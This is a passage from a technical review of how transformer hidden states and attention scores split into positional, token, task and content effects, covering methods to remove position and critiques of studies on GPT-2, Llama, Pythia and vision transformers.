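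The right baseline is uncertain. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.8/√d, which is 0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Llama 2. By that standard, even GPT-2's value is above chance. A baseline of 0.1 would be appropriate if the hidden states varied in only about 64 dimensions, which is plausible because a few directions dominate them. Song and Zhong also describe their measure as an average over pairs of vectors in one place and as a maximum in another, and for random vectors the maximum would be much higher than the average.

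For Llama 2, the cosines mainly test the dominant direction of the positional effects and provide little information about the weaker directions. They also don't show whether position is orthogonal to the current token, because most of the token's contribution is in Song and Zhong's residual, not in their context effect.

### Positional effects without position vectors

GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to its input, so a positional effect is expected. But positional effects also occur in models that add no such vector, even those without any position encoding. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied how these effects arise. It trained several variants of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, some with position encodings and some without, on another 50 billion tokens. It then averaged hidden states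 over 32,000 text samples to obtain the mean at each position, which it calls a positional vector.

The causal mask lets each position attend to a different number of tokens, but this alone does not create a positional effect. Dong and colleagues show that if the first layer's attention weighted all available tokens equally, its expected output would be the same at every position. The average of four random tokens has the same expected value as the average of four hundred. The expected output differs between positions only when attention weights some tokens more than others.

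For example, suppose that each token passes on a value of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that attention gives the +1 tokens three times as much weight. At the first position, the output is 0 on average, because attention has only one token to weight. At the second position, half of all pairs contain one token of each kind and give (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the other pairs cancel out, so the average is 0.25. At the third position it is 0.34, and in long texts it approaches 0.5. The average changes quickly at first and then levels off. Dong and colleagues found the same shape when they simulated attention that favors some tokens in this way.

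In their trained models, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct means after the first layer, but by the seventh layer the means were distinct at all positions. The later positions get this information from the first few. In the model without encodings, Dong and colleagues removed the positional effects of the first four tokens from the vectors that attention passes on. The position means beyond token 256 then had a cosine of −0.18 with the original ones, compared with 0.90 when they instead removed the positional effects of tokens 4 to 256. In a variant whose attention reached back only 512 tokens, the number of distinct position means grew by about 512 with each layer, as if the information were spreading from the start of the text.

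Other studies also point to the causal mask. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) averaged hidden states over 2,000 random strings and found individual dimensions that changed steadily with position. Perturbation experiments indicated that these changes came mainly from the mask, not the position encodings. Lequeu and colleagues' models read text in both directions, so they have no causal mask. The version with rotary encoding retained only weak information about a text's large-scale structure.

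The mask provides a fairly crude position signal, however. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models with a mask but no encoding could learn to favor the beginning of a sequence but not the end, while models with rotary or sinusoidal encodings learned both. A masked transformer without encodings has been proved capable of recovering absolute position exactly. But *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) objects that the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that some sufficiently large network can recover position, not that an ordinary trained one does.

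In a rotary model, adding 1,000 to every position number leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, so it also leaves the hidden states unchanged. The positional effect must therefore come entirely from the preceding text. A later token usually has more text about the topic, more examples of the task and more tokens to attend to before it, and the position mean includes the average effect of all this. Averaging over more passages can't separate position from the amount of preceding text, because a token at position 400 always has 399 tokens before it.

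*Short Data, Long Context* (2026) removes variation in content by feeding a model the same token over and over. In rotary models and models without positional encodings, this works only if at least one token is different, such as a start marker. Otherwise attention averages identical vectors, which gives the same result whatever the attention weights, so every position has the same hidden state.

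### The first token

The first token in a text often receives a very large share of the attention from later positions, making it an attention sink, and its hidden state can have a far larger norm than the others. If one position mean out of 512 has 100 times the norm of each of the rest, it contributes about 95% of the positional sum of squares. A researcher who included the first token might conclude that position occupies a single direction, when that direction is only the first token's.

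This outlier may not be an effect of position. In models with a start marker, the marker always occupies the first position, so the two effects can't be separated in normal use. Ruscio and colleagues separated them by moving the marker to the ninth position in Llama 3.2 and Mistral. The attention sink moved with the marker, which received over 90% of the attention from later tokens in the most affected head. When an uncommon word replaced the marker at the first position, attention to that position in Llama fell below 5%. The outlier is therefore mainly a token effect in these two models. Qwen 2.5 has no start marker, and its sink is whichever token comes first, so its outlier does depend on position.

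Leaving out the first token, as Song and Zhong do, loses little information about content. Ruscio and colleagues tried to identify the topic of a passage from the hidden states at the positions that receive the most attention, and did no better than chance. But leaving out the first token doesn't remove its influence on later hidden states, because attention has already carried it there.

### Four ways to remove position

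The methods differ in whether they need to know a token's position and in how they treat directions that position shares with other factors.

| Method | Result | May delete by mistake | Leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the position mean | h − μ_t | average content at that position | position interactions |
| Project out the span of positional effects | h − UUᵀh | token and task effects in the same directions | weaker positional directions |
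| Fit position jointly with other factors | h − W_pos e_t | average effect of reading more text | position interactions |
| Apply one fixed linear map | Ch | nothing, if an exact map exists | position interactions, sometimes enlarged |

**Subtracting position means** is the simplest method, and both Dong and colleagues and Yan and colleagues use it. It makes the average hidden state zero at every position in the sample, but it does not make the hidden states independent of position. In Yan and colleagues' models, the hidden state early in a sequence lies between the vectors of the possible tasks and moves toward the correct one as evidence accumulates. If the tasks are equally common, these movements cancel out in the position mean, so subtracting the mean does not remove them. One could still use the size of the task component to estimate how much text the model has read.

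It also matters whether a researcher subtracts μ_t or only π_t. The choice is harmless in an analysis of variance, but it can have a drastic effect if the edited vector goes back into the model. Dong and colleagues removed each in turn from the vectors that attention reads from the first four tokens in their rotary model. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing μ_t raised perplexity from 6 to 12, while removing only π_t raised it above 1,000, even though this was nominally the smaller change. This is probably because the remaining vectors resembled an average later token, and the heavy attention to the start of the text fed this average into every position.

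**Projecting out the span** removes the part of the hidden state h that lies in the directions along which positional effects vary. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, so the operation subtracts UUᵀh from h. The same operation applies at every position, so it can be used when the position is unknown or outside the sampled range. It also removes any interactions with position that lie in the span.

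Projecting out the positional directions also removes part of a token effect, and how much depends on the angles between them. If a token effect has a cosine of 0.05 with each of 11 perpendicular positional directions, projection removes 11 × 0.05², or about 3%, of its squared length. With a cosine of 0.19 and nine directions, it removes 32%. Removing fewer directions reduces this loss but leaves more of the positional effect behind. Ruscio and colleagues projected out only the single direction that best predicted position. They report that the position dependence of attention resisted this kind of targeted removal.

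Fitting position jointly with tokens and tasks avoids the overcorrection that simple subtraction causes when some tokens are more common at certain positions. It can't separate two factors that always change together, as when a start marker occurs only at the first position. It also can't separate the effect of position from the effect of having read more text, unless the regression includes the amount of evidence as a separate factor and that amount varies at a given position.

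A joint fit usually has one vector for each position, so passages of 512 tokens need 512 vectors. Because the curve is smooth, about ten cosine waves, each with its own vector, should describe GPT-2's positional effects nearly as well with much less data. Such a fit would have to exclude the first token, and it would be a poor choice for data like the addition problems.

**A fixed linear map** would combine the advantages of the other methods. Yan and colleagues define a matrix C that maps every position mean to zero and leaves every task and token effect unchanged. For example, suppose position means point along (1, 0) and token effects along (1, 1). Projecting out position turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), which removes half of its squared length. The map C(x, y) = (y, y) also sends (1, 0) to zero but leaves (1, 1) unchanged.

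Such a map exists only if the span of the position means shares no direction with the span of the task and token effects. The two spans need not be perpendicular, but if the angle between them is small, the map can amplify interactions and noise while leaving the task and token effects unchanged. For example, if position effects point along (1, 0) and token effects along (10, 1), the map is C(x, y) = (10y, y), which turns a deviation of (0, 1) into (10, 1), about ten times as long.

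Yan and colleagues assume this condition to prove that later layers could compute correct predictions, but they do not claim that trained models generally satisfy it. It could hold in their small models, where three tasks and six tokens take up at most nine of 128 dimensions. In GPT-2, about 50,000 token effects almost certainly span all 768 dimensions. If so, any position mean is a combination of token effects, and no exact map can exist. Researchers could still look for an approximate map or restrict the analysis to a small set of tokens.

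If the edited hidden states go back into the model, none of the four methods keeps position out of the later layers. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) shows this for rotary models that process images. With the rotations switched off in only the first six layers, the later layers rebuilt the positional structure, and a normalized measure of it was 0.50 to 0.71 in layer 11. For an analysis of several layers, position has to be removed at each one separately.

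### Checking with a position classifier

A direct test of removal is to train a classifier to predict position from the edited hidden state. If it does no better than chance on new texts, the state contains no positional information that this type of classifier can use. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) used a suitable design for a different purpose. It trained a logistic regression classifier on 1,000 prompts to predict an item's place in a list of 20, where chance is 5%, and measured accuracy on another 1,000, with eight repetitions on fresh prompts. A second classifier predicted which of 82 objects the item was. Because the objects were in random order, this label was independent of position. If the removal works, accuracy for position should fall to 5% and accuracy for the object should not change. If both fall, the method has removed content along with position.

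Testing whether subtracting the position means removes positional information requires three separate sets of texts: one to estimate the means, one to train a classifier to predict position, and one to test it. If the first two sets are the same, subtraction makes the average hidden state at each position exactly zero in the training data. A linear classifier then has almost nothing to learn from and will fail on new texts even if their hidden states still contain positional information.

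With separate sets, the opposite problem can occur. An estimated position mean contains some random error, and subtracting it leaves the same error in every hidden state at that position, which a classifier can learn to recognize. If hidden states are roughly normally distributed, with the same spread at each position, errors in means estimated from n texts separate two positions by about √(2d/n) standard deviations along the best direction in d dimensions. For Llama 2 with 4,096 dimensions and 6,400 texts, this is 1.1 standard deviations. An ideal classifier could then tell two positions apart 71% of the time, even though the true positional effect is gone. Ten times as many texts would reduce this to 57%, close to chance (50%).

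A linear classifier mostly detects differences between averages, but position can also affect how widely hidden states vary. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the variation within each combination of task and token is larger at early positions, where the model has little evidence about the task. A nonlinear classifier could use this difference to distinguish early from late positions even after every position mean is zero. This matters little when comparing average token effects, but it would undermine a claim that the edited hidden states contain no information about position.

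### Longer texts through altered position means

Dong and colleagues used position means to explain why language models fail on texts longer than those in their training. They ran Llama 3 8B on texts twice its limit of 8,192 tokens. Perplexity rose from 7 to over 1,000, and the position means beyond the limit had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with those within it. By itself this is only a correlation, since such texts also contain distances between tokens that a rotary model was not trained on.

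Their stronger evidence comes from editing the TinyLlama variant without position encodings, which has a limit of 2,048 tokens. At the fourth layer, they subtracted the position mean from each hidden state and added one from a stretched version of the original curve. With a stretch factor of two, a token at position 4,000 receives roughly the mean that used to belong to position 2,000, so the model never encounters an unfamiliar mean. They left the first four positions alone because the others depend on them. They also scaled up the new vectors slightly because the effect of the stretching faded in later layers.

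On a collection of books, the unedited model had a perplexity of 12 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at twice that length. Stretching the position means reduced perplexity at the longer length to 15.6, compared with 17.1 for an existing method that multiplies all attention scores by a constant. This is good evidence that unfamiliar position means cause much of the failure in this model. At four times the original limit, however, stretching the means did worse than scaling the attention scores, with a perplexity of 74 against 47. The settings for such long texts also more than doubled perplexity on short ones. In a second model without encodings, which Dong and colleagues trained from scratch, the two methods did about equally well at four times the limit.

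Dong and colleagues demonstrated the replacement method only on models without position encodings, which are rare. In a rotary model, replacing the position means would not change the rotations that attention applies to distant tokens. Later work has tried other approaches. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* rescales one of the dimensions that track position, so that models depend less on where the relevant information is in a text. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) removes the encodings from models that already have them. *Short Data, Long Context* uses its repeated-token inputs to compare hidden states before and after further training that extends a model's context from 2,048 to 128,000 tokens.

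## Position and content in attention scores

Attention can depend on where a token is or on what its hidden state contains. The decomposition helps to tell these apart because an attention score is a product of two hidden states. In an attention head, the query at position i is the hidden state h_i times one matrix, and the key at position j is h_j times another. A single matrix W can stand for both multiplications, so the score is

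s_ij = h_iᵀ W h_j

Here h is the rescaled vector that enters the attention layer, and W includes the usual scaling constant. Each head has its own W. In GPT-2, W is a 768 × 768 matrix, but queries and keys have only 64 dimensions.

### Four terms in one score

Each hidden state can be written as h = μ + π + c, where μ is the overall mean, π is the positional effect and c is the content part. The content part consists of the token and task effects, all interactions and the within-cell remainder. Song and Zhong set μ to zero for simplicity and expand the query-key product into four terms.

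| Term | Formula | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Position–position | π_iᵀWπ_j | a preference of one position for another, whatever the text |
| Position–content | π_iᵀWc_j | a preference of one position for certain content |
| Content–position | c_iᵀWπ_j | a preference of certain content for a position |
| Content–content | c_iᵀWc_j | a match between two pieces of content |

Suppose that the first coordinate of a hidden state encodes position and the second encodes content. W multiplies the product of the position coordinates by 1 and the product of the content coordinates by 3. The query comes from the hidden state (2, 1), and the two keys come from (2, −1) and (1, 1). The first key gets 4 from position and −3 from content, for a score of 1. The second gets 2 from position and 3 from content, for a score of 5. After softmax, the second key receives 98% of the attention, even though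 the first has the larger position term.

If μ is not zero, there are five more terms. Three of them have μ on the key side, so they are the same for every key. They have no effect because softmax cancels any amount added equally to all scores. The other two, μᵀWπ_j and μᵀWc_j, are fixed preferences for certain positions or contents regardless of the query. Song and Zhong compared the terms of a GPT-2 head with and without μ and concluded that μ hardly affects the interpretation. Because of the cancellation, a term's importance depends on how much it varies from key to key rather than on its size.

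### Induction heads and local attention

Induction heads continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text. If a text contains "sea mer" and later "sea" again, an induction head at the second "sea" attends to "mer" and makes it a more likely next token. In the standard explanation, a head in an earlier layer attends to the preceding token and copies its identity, so the hidden state at "mer" records that "sea" came before it. The induction head then matches the current "sea" with this record.

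An attention map alone can't show whether a head matches tokens or attends at a fixed distance. If the second "sea" comes 50 tokens after the first, a head that always attends 49 places back produces the same map as one that matches tokens. Song and Zhong therefore plotted the four terms separately for GPT-2 heads with three attention patterns. The position–position term produced most of the pattern in heads that attended to neighboring tokens. The content–content term produced most of it in heads that attended to earlier copies of the current token or to the tokens that followed those copies. They conclude that induction heads match token information and do not memorize relative positions. The evidence is a set of plots for selected heads, though Song and Zhong report many similar heads in GPT-2 and BLOOM.

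Induction still depends partly on position. The information that "sea" came before "mer" counts as content in the hidden state at "mer", but a head that attends by position put it there. The split between position and content describes one head at a time and does not show where the content came from.

The position–position term may also explain why so many heads attend locally. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, mostly in the early layers, this term is highest at the query's own position for over 80% of positions. Because positional effects form a smooth curve, the term is almost as high for close neighbors, which therefore also receive much of the attention. Song and Zhong added μ to the positional effects for this test because it strengthened the pattern, so the fixed preferences are not always negligible.

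### Positional structure in the weights

Song and Zhong also looked for a separation of position and content in W itself. They report that most heads roughly follow the form

W ≈ VLVᵀ + D + noise.

The columns of V are the main directions of the positional effects, L is a small matrix that weights pairs of these directions, and D is diagonal. In this decomposition, L controls attention by position, and D gives high scores to pairs of similar hidden states if its entries are all about equal. To find this structure, the researchers removed the diagonal of W, rotated the rest so that the positional directions came first, and set small entries to zero. In many GPT-2 heads, the remaining entries were concentrated in a corner of about 20 × 20, or 400 of the matrix's 590,000 entries.

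The mixed terms disappear under ideal conditions. Suppose that D is a number a times the identity matrix and that all content is perpendicular to the positional directions. Then VLVᵀ maps content to zero, and D contributes only a(π_i · c_j), which is also zero. The score becomes

s_ij = π_iᵀ(VLVᵀ + aI)π_j + a(c_i · c_j).

Orthogonality alone would not keep position and content separate in the attention score. In the two-dimensional example, position and content are perpendicular, but a W with a nonzero entry in its upper right corner would still multiply the query's position by the key's content.

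Song and Zhong prove a more general result that allows W to contain mixed parts. They assume that W is the sum of four matrices, one for each type of term, and that each matrix is built from a few position or content vectors. The exponential of the score, which softmax uses, is then approximately a product of four factors, each controlled by its own matrix. The relative error is at most proportional to the largest cosine between a position vector and a content vector. Near-orthogonality would therefore let training adjust one term with little effect on the others. GPT-2, where positional and context effects are nearly orthogonal, fits this account much better than Llama 2. The theorem describes an advantage of near-orthogonality but does not show that models develop it for this reason.

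The diagonal part is weaker evidence than it looks. W has rank at most 64 in GPT-2, whereas a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has rank 768. The "noise" must therefore cancel D in most directions, so it can't be small overall even if each entry is small. Any head that compares queries and keys along the same 64 directions will also tend to show a diagonal. If those directions are random, the diagonal entries are about eight times as large as typical other entries, but they account for only 8% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

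### Splitting attention into channels

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, January 2026) extends Song and Zhong's approach to models that divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. It compares two models of the same size, each with 12 layers of 12 heads. ViT-B/16 was trained on labeled images and uses 196 patches per image, while DINOv2-B/14 was trained without labels and uses 256. The analysis covers 5,000 images from ImageNet.

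Doshi and colleagues first ran an analysis of variance on the hidden states at each layer, with patch position as the only factor. They defined content as what remains after subtracting the overall mean and the positional effect. They then trained logistic regression classifiers to identify a patch's position. Accuracy with the full hidden states was nearly perfect in early layers and about 20% in the deepest ones, but it was no better than chance with the content part alone.

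The second result is weak evidence that the content part is free of positional information, because Doshi and colleagues apparently trained and tested the classifiers on the same images they used to compute the averages, which guarantees chance accuracy for a linear classifier.

The second stage is a singular value decomposition of W, which Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, had already used to study such models. It rewrites the score as a sum over separate channels, or modes:

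s_ij = Σ λ_m (h_i · u_m)(h_j · v_m)

Mode m contributes strongly to the attention score when the query's hidden state lies along u_m and the key's lies along v_m, and λ_m is the mode's strength. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v vectors. For example, if u_m matches eyes and v_m matches heads, the mode makes patches with eyes attend to patches with heads. Each attention head has 64 modes, for a total of 9,216 in each model.

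Combining the two stages shows which factors drive each mode. Doshi and colleagues replace each hidden state in the formula with its mean, positional or content part, which gives nine combinations per mode. They square the contributions to get an "energy" and average the two directions of each mixed pair, which leaves six types.

Content–content interactions had the most energy in both models, followed by content–position interactions, and together they were especially dominant in deeper layers. DINOv2 had more energy in content–position interactions than ViT at every layer, and its energy was spread over more modes. The paper plots these energies but doesn't give percentages. One kind of interaction dominated most modes, and whole heads specialized similarly.

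Some of the choices behind these measurements make them hard to interpret. Energy includes contributions that are equal for all keys, even though softmax cancels them. Averaging the two directions treats a head that attends to the top of the image when processing an eye the same as one that attends to eyes when processing a patch at the top. The energies also appear to be normalized within each type of interaction before the types are compared. If so, a mode can look positional because it has a large share of its head's positional energy, even if the head has very little of that energy.

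### The first layer of GPT-2 without averaging

In GPT-2's first layer, the split doesn't require any sample of texts. The input there is exactly a token embedding e plus a position vector p, both of which can be read from the model's weights. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, use this to write the score, up to a scaling constant, as

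s_ij = (e_i + p_i)ᵀW(e_j + p_j) / (r_i r_j) + bᵀ(e_j + p_j) / r_j.

Here r is the standard deviation of the coordinates of e + p, which the model divides by before attention, and b comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to its queries. Multiplying out gives six terms, four of which correspond to those in Song and Zhong's split, with the token embedding in place of content. The other two depend only on the key and are fixed preferences for certain tokens or positions, much like the two remaining terms with μ. The separation is not quite complete because r depends on both the token and its position.

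Kamoda and colleagues calculated the token–token term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary to study how the model reassembles words split into several tokens. For the current token "iens", the two highest-scoring earlier tokens in head 7 were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Across the vocabulary, high scores in this head predicted which pairs of tokens are common in real text, with an accuracy measure (AUROC) of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Head 1 had an AUROC of 0.40 because it mostly matches identical tokens.

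The two purely positional terms favor nearby tokens. One rises almost steadily toward the current position, and the other adds a wave-like variation. These two terms alone predicted head 7's average attention from position 500 in real text quite well. In head 1, the token–token term ranged from about −50 to 100 and outweighed the positional comparison term, which ranged from −40 to 0. As a result, the head attended mainly to the current token.

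Kamoda and colleagues then removed each term in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. Removing the two mixed terms changed the weights least, which supports treating position and token separately in this layer. Removing the fixed preference for certain tokens changed them considerably. In head 7, the correlation between this preference and token frequency was −0.68, so rare tokens attract more attention.

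This method avoids sampling error and covers combinations that rarely occur in text, but it works only where token and position are still separate inputs. The first layer's attention and feed-forward network mix them, so after that layer researchers have to go back to averages. Models without learned position vectors have no p to separate, and recent ones such as Llama 3 also lack the constant that produces the two fixed preferences.

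### From a score to the model's output

A large score term shows what a head responds to, but the head may still have little influence on the output. The attention weights multiply value vectors, which the head computes from the same hidden states with another matrix. The weighted sum goes into the residual stream, where later layers may not use it.

The first token can receive most of a head's attention and still contribute little to its output. *TriAttention* (2026) notes that tokens that act as attention sinks tend to have value vectors close to zero. Kamoda and colleagues cite a measurement in GPT-2 Medium in which the start marker's value vector was 19.4 times shorter than average. If a head there gives 90% of its attention to the start marker and 10% to an ordinary token, the ordinary token contributes about twice as much to the head's output. Splitting the attention scores into position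 and content doesn't reveal this, nor does it show what the head copies. A head can attend to a token because of its position and then copy that token's content, as the first head in the induction mechanism does.

A direct test would remove one term from a head's scores, run the rest of the model and measure the change in the model's predictions. None of the three studies does this. Kamoda and colleagues come closest, but they measure only the change in attention weights. The direct test could still miss a real contribution if other heads compensate for the missing term.

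### Scores in rotary models

In a rotary model, position affects the scores even after a researcher has removed all positional effects from the hidden states. With the rotation R, the score is

s_ij = (W_q h_i)ᵀ R(j − i) (W_k h_j),

where W_q and W_k produce the query and the key. In effect, there is a different W for every distance. Suppose that a query and a key are both (1, 0) and that the rotation is 0.1 radians per position. The score is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 10 and −0.42 at distance 20, although the content never changes. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* proves that any nontrivial rotary head attends unevenly even when all its input vectors are identical.

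The terms with μ on the key side therefore no longer cancel, and the product of μ with itself becomes a function of distance alone. *TriAttention* measured a very similar function by replacing each head's pre-rotation queries and keys with their averages. In Qwen3-8B, queries and keys were tightly clustered around these averages in about 90% of the 1,152 heads. The distance curve computed from the averages had a mean correlation of more than 0.5 with actual scores in this model and two others. Much of the position dependence in these models thus comes from μ, a part of the hidden state that an analysis of variance attributes to neither position nor content.

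The product of the query's content with μ can also matter. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a small rotary model on sequences in which a number specifies how many places to look back. In a layer that looked back by that number, the keys all pointed in nearly the same direction, while the query's angle depended on the number. The rotation then aligned the query with the key at the right distance. A term with the same key for every position therefore solves the task in this model, though it would have no effect in GPT-2.

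The content–content term is the hardest to interpret. *LLM Biases* (2026) points out that the effect of distance on a rotary score depends on the query and key, so the score has no clean positional factor. Moving a token further away can raise its score for one query and lower it for another.

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) tests attention heads without splitting the score. The test gives language models a list of 256 people and their favorite colors, then swaps parts of the list. A head is positional if its attention stays in the same places after a swap, and symbolic if its attention moves with the words. A head can fully meet both criteria only if it attends to all earlier tokens equally. In Gemma 2, heads in early layers were mostly positional and those in late layers mostly symbolic. Fast rotations generally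 went with positional behavior and slow ones with symbolic behavior. The test works for any kind of position encoding, but it does not show whether a head's positional behavior comes from the hidden states or from the rotation.

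## The token effect

The token effect ν_a is the average hidden state at token a, taken over many contexts, minus the overall average. Each layer has its own set of token effects. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares words in language models in a similar way, averaging each word's hidden states over natural sentences and subtracting the mean over the vocabulary. That mean counts every word once, whereas an average over all hidden states counts frequent words more, but the choice only shifts all of a layer's token effects by the same vector.

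### Embedding, token effect and output vector

A model's weights already contain an input embedding and an output vector for each token. The output vector is the token's row in the matrix that produces the logits. Some models, including GPT-2, use one matrix for both, so the two vectors are identical.

The token effect starts out as the embedding and then moves away from it. The residual stream is a running sum of updates, so averaging it over all occurrences of token a and subtracting the overall average gives

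ν_a(ℓ) = ν_a(0) + Σ (average update at a − average update at all tokens),

where the sum runs over layers 1 to ℓ and ν_a(0) is the embedding minus the average embedding. (In GPT-2, this requires every token to be equally common at every position.) The embedding is fixed once training ends, but the updates depend on the texts in the sample. "Francisco" usually follows "San", so attention usually brings information about "San" to it. This information becomes part of the token effect of "Francisco", because averaging removes only the parts of the context that vary.

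Adding the output vector of "San" to the hidden state raises the score of "San" as the next token. At the last layer, the token effect of "San" should instead raise the scores of "Francisco" and "Diego", because a model predicts these words after "San".

Some researchers average hidden states by the next token instead of the current one. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) defines the vector for "dog" as the average hidden state at positions just before "dog", where the current token might be "the" or "her". At the input, this vector is the average embedding of those current tokens, and at the last layer it is the average state from which the model predicts "dog". *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* groups hidden states the same way, so its variance shares do not measure the effect of the current token.

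### The token's share of the variance by layer

In a rotary model, the hidden state before the first layer is simply the embedding, so the current token explains all of the variance. The share falls once attention adds information from the context. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, measured the decline in two sizes each of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They collected about 12 million hidden states per layer from a sample of books and split the total variance V into two parts:

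V_between = Σ p_a ‖ν_a‖² and V_within = Σ p_a V_a.

Here p_a is the frequency of token a, and V_a is the variance of its hidden states around their own mean. The share V_between/V fell with depth in all six models. In GPT-2, however, V_between itself grew at every layer except the last. Its share fell because the variation within tokens grew faster.

Common tokens dominate these averages. "His" occurs 94,718 times in the sample and "winked" 229 times, so the token effect of "his" has 414 times as much weight. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira also don't separate position or task effects from token effects, so the effect of any context that regularly accompanies a token counts toward the token's share.

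The decline does not occur in every model. In the small models of Yan and colleagues, task and token together explain more of the variance in later layers than in earlier ones. The artificial sequences used with these models contain little else that could affect the prediction, whereas in natural text the later layers keep adding information that neither the task label nor the token label covers.

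### Why an older figure of 5% measures something else

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) studied BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. Its best-known result is that a single fixed vector per word explains, on average, less than 5% of the variance in that word's hidden states. This does not imply that token effects account for less than 5% of the variance in hidden states.

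Ethayarajh's measure takes all hidden states of one word and calculates how much of their variance lies along the strongest direction. It then subtracts the same quantity for randomly chosen words. Because the calculation covers one word at a time, it doesn't measure how far apart different words are. Suppose each word's hidden states form a small round cloud in 768 dimensions and the clouds are far apart. The token then explains almost all of the total variance, but the strongest direction within a cloud accounts for only about 1/768 of that cloud's variance.

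This example measures variance around each word's mean. The formula in Ethayarajh's paper does not subtract the mean, but the reported values suggest that the calculation did. Without the subtraction, the share along the strongest direction must be at least ‖m‖² divided by the average of ‖h‖², where m is the word's mean hidden state. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira list both quantities for 34 tokens in the middle layer of BERT, and their ratio ranges from 0.49 for "once" to 0.83 for "winked". Ethayarajh reports an average share below 0.05 at every layer of BERT, even before subtracting the value for random words. The calculation therefore probably removed each word's mean, the most obvious candidate for the fixed vector whose usefulness was in question.

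Another of Ethayarajh's measures, self-similarity, comes closer to the size of the token effect. It is the average cosine between hidden states of the same word in different contexts, minus the average cosine between hidden states of random words. If all hidden states have length 1, the first average is about ‖m_a‖² for a common word a, and the second is ‖μ‖². Averaging the difference over words, weighted by frequency, gives V_between.

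Dividing the adjusted self-similarity by the total variance, 1 − ‖μ‖², gives the share of variance that the token explains. The division matters most in the last layer of GPT-2, where even random words have a cosine close to 1. If the average cosine were 0.99 for random words and 0.995 for the same word, the adjusted self-similarity would be only 0.005. Ethayarajh reads values near zero as a sign that hidden states depend almost entirely on context, but the total variance in this example would be only 0.01, so the token would explain half of it. Self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, which agrees with Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's result, but part of the fall may reflect the growing overall mean.

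### Word and grammatical class in six language models

Houghton and colleagues report the word's share of the total variance, along with its interaction with a second factor. They studied three sizes of Pythia, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and three sizes of OPT-BabyLM, trained on roughly 100 million words of the kind of language available to children. Their sample was 41,095 English sentences with grammatical labels.

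The part-of-speech analysis compares the noun and verb uses of 78 word forms, and the grammatical-role analysis compares the subject and object uses of 49 nouns. Each inflected form counts as a separate word, because grouping "walk" with "walking" would mix different tokens. The split-half method corrects all the components for sampling noise.

The table shows percentages of the total variance at the last layer, with part of speech before the slash and grammatical role after it. The context column shows what remains after subtracting the other three.

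| Model | Word | Class | Interaction | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-BabyLM 125M | 36 / 38 | 3.1 / 2.1 | 4.2 / 1.9 | 56 / 58 |
| OPT-BabyLM 350M | 31 / 33 | 2.5 / 1.8 | 4.7 / 2.2 | 62 / 63 |
| OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 26 / 26 | 1.5 / 1.1 | 3.2 / 1.9 | 70 / 71 |
| Pythia 160M | 22 / 28 | 2.5 / 2.6 | 7.5 / 3.1 | 68 / 66 |
| Pythia 410M | 20 / 28 | 3.0 / 2.4 | 7.6 / 2.9 | 69 / 67 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 19 / 25 | 2.4 / 2.4 | 6.8 / 2.8 | 72 / 70 |

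Across all six models and both categories, the word accounts for 19 to 38% of the variance, class for 1 to 3%, their interaction for 2 to 8%, and the rest of the context for 56 to 72%. The word's share is smaller in larger models of the same family. These figures apply to words that are reasonably common in both classes. The shares could be quite different for punctuation and words such as "the", which ordinary text also contains.

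The interaction makes up 10 to 25% of the differences between cell means for part of speech and 5 to 9% for grammatical role, although it looks small in the table. Additivity is therefore a better approximation for subjects and objects than for nouns and verbs. The interaction is below 1% at the input and grows with depth, as expected, because separating nouns from verbs requires context that the model has not yet processed at the input.

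The word and class effects are nearly orthogonal, so removing the class direction leaves more than 99% of the word effect intact. But 11 to 24% of the interaction for part of speech, and 7 to 18% for grammatical role, lies in the space that the word and class effects span. This is 3.5 to 11 times as much as for randomly oriented vectors. Projecting the word and class effects out of a hidden state therefore also removes part of the interaction.

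A test on individual words shows more clearly what the interaction contains. Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction from the hidden states and trained a classifier to tell the noun uses of a word from its verb uses. In the largest Pythia model, the classifier was 94% accurate, compared with 50% for shuffled labels. For subjects and objects, it was 84% accurate. The model therefore distinguishes the two uses of a word such as "walk" partly along directions that it does not use in the same way for other words.

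The interaction might come from context alone, since the verb "walk" tends to follow different words than the noun. To check this, Houghton and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the one before it, using a linear map fitted on other words. The predictions accounted for only 8 to 21% of the interaction at the last layer, and a nonlinear map did little better. This rules out, as the main explanation, context that the model carries forward in the same way for every word. It doesn't show that the model stores a separate entry for "walk" as a verb, because the interaction could also arise when the model combines the word with its context.

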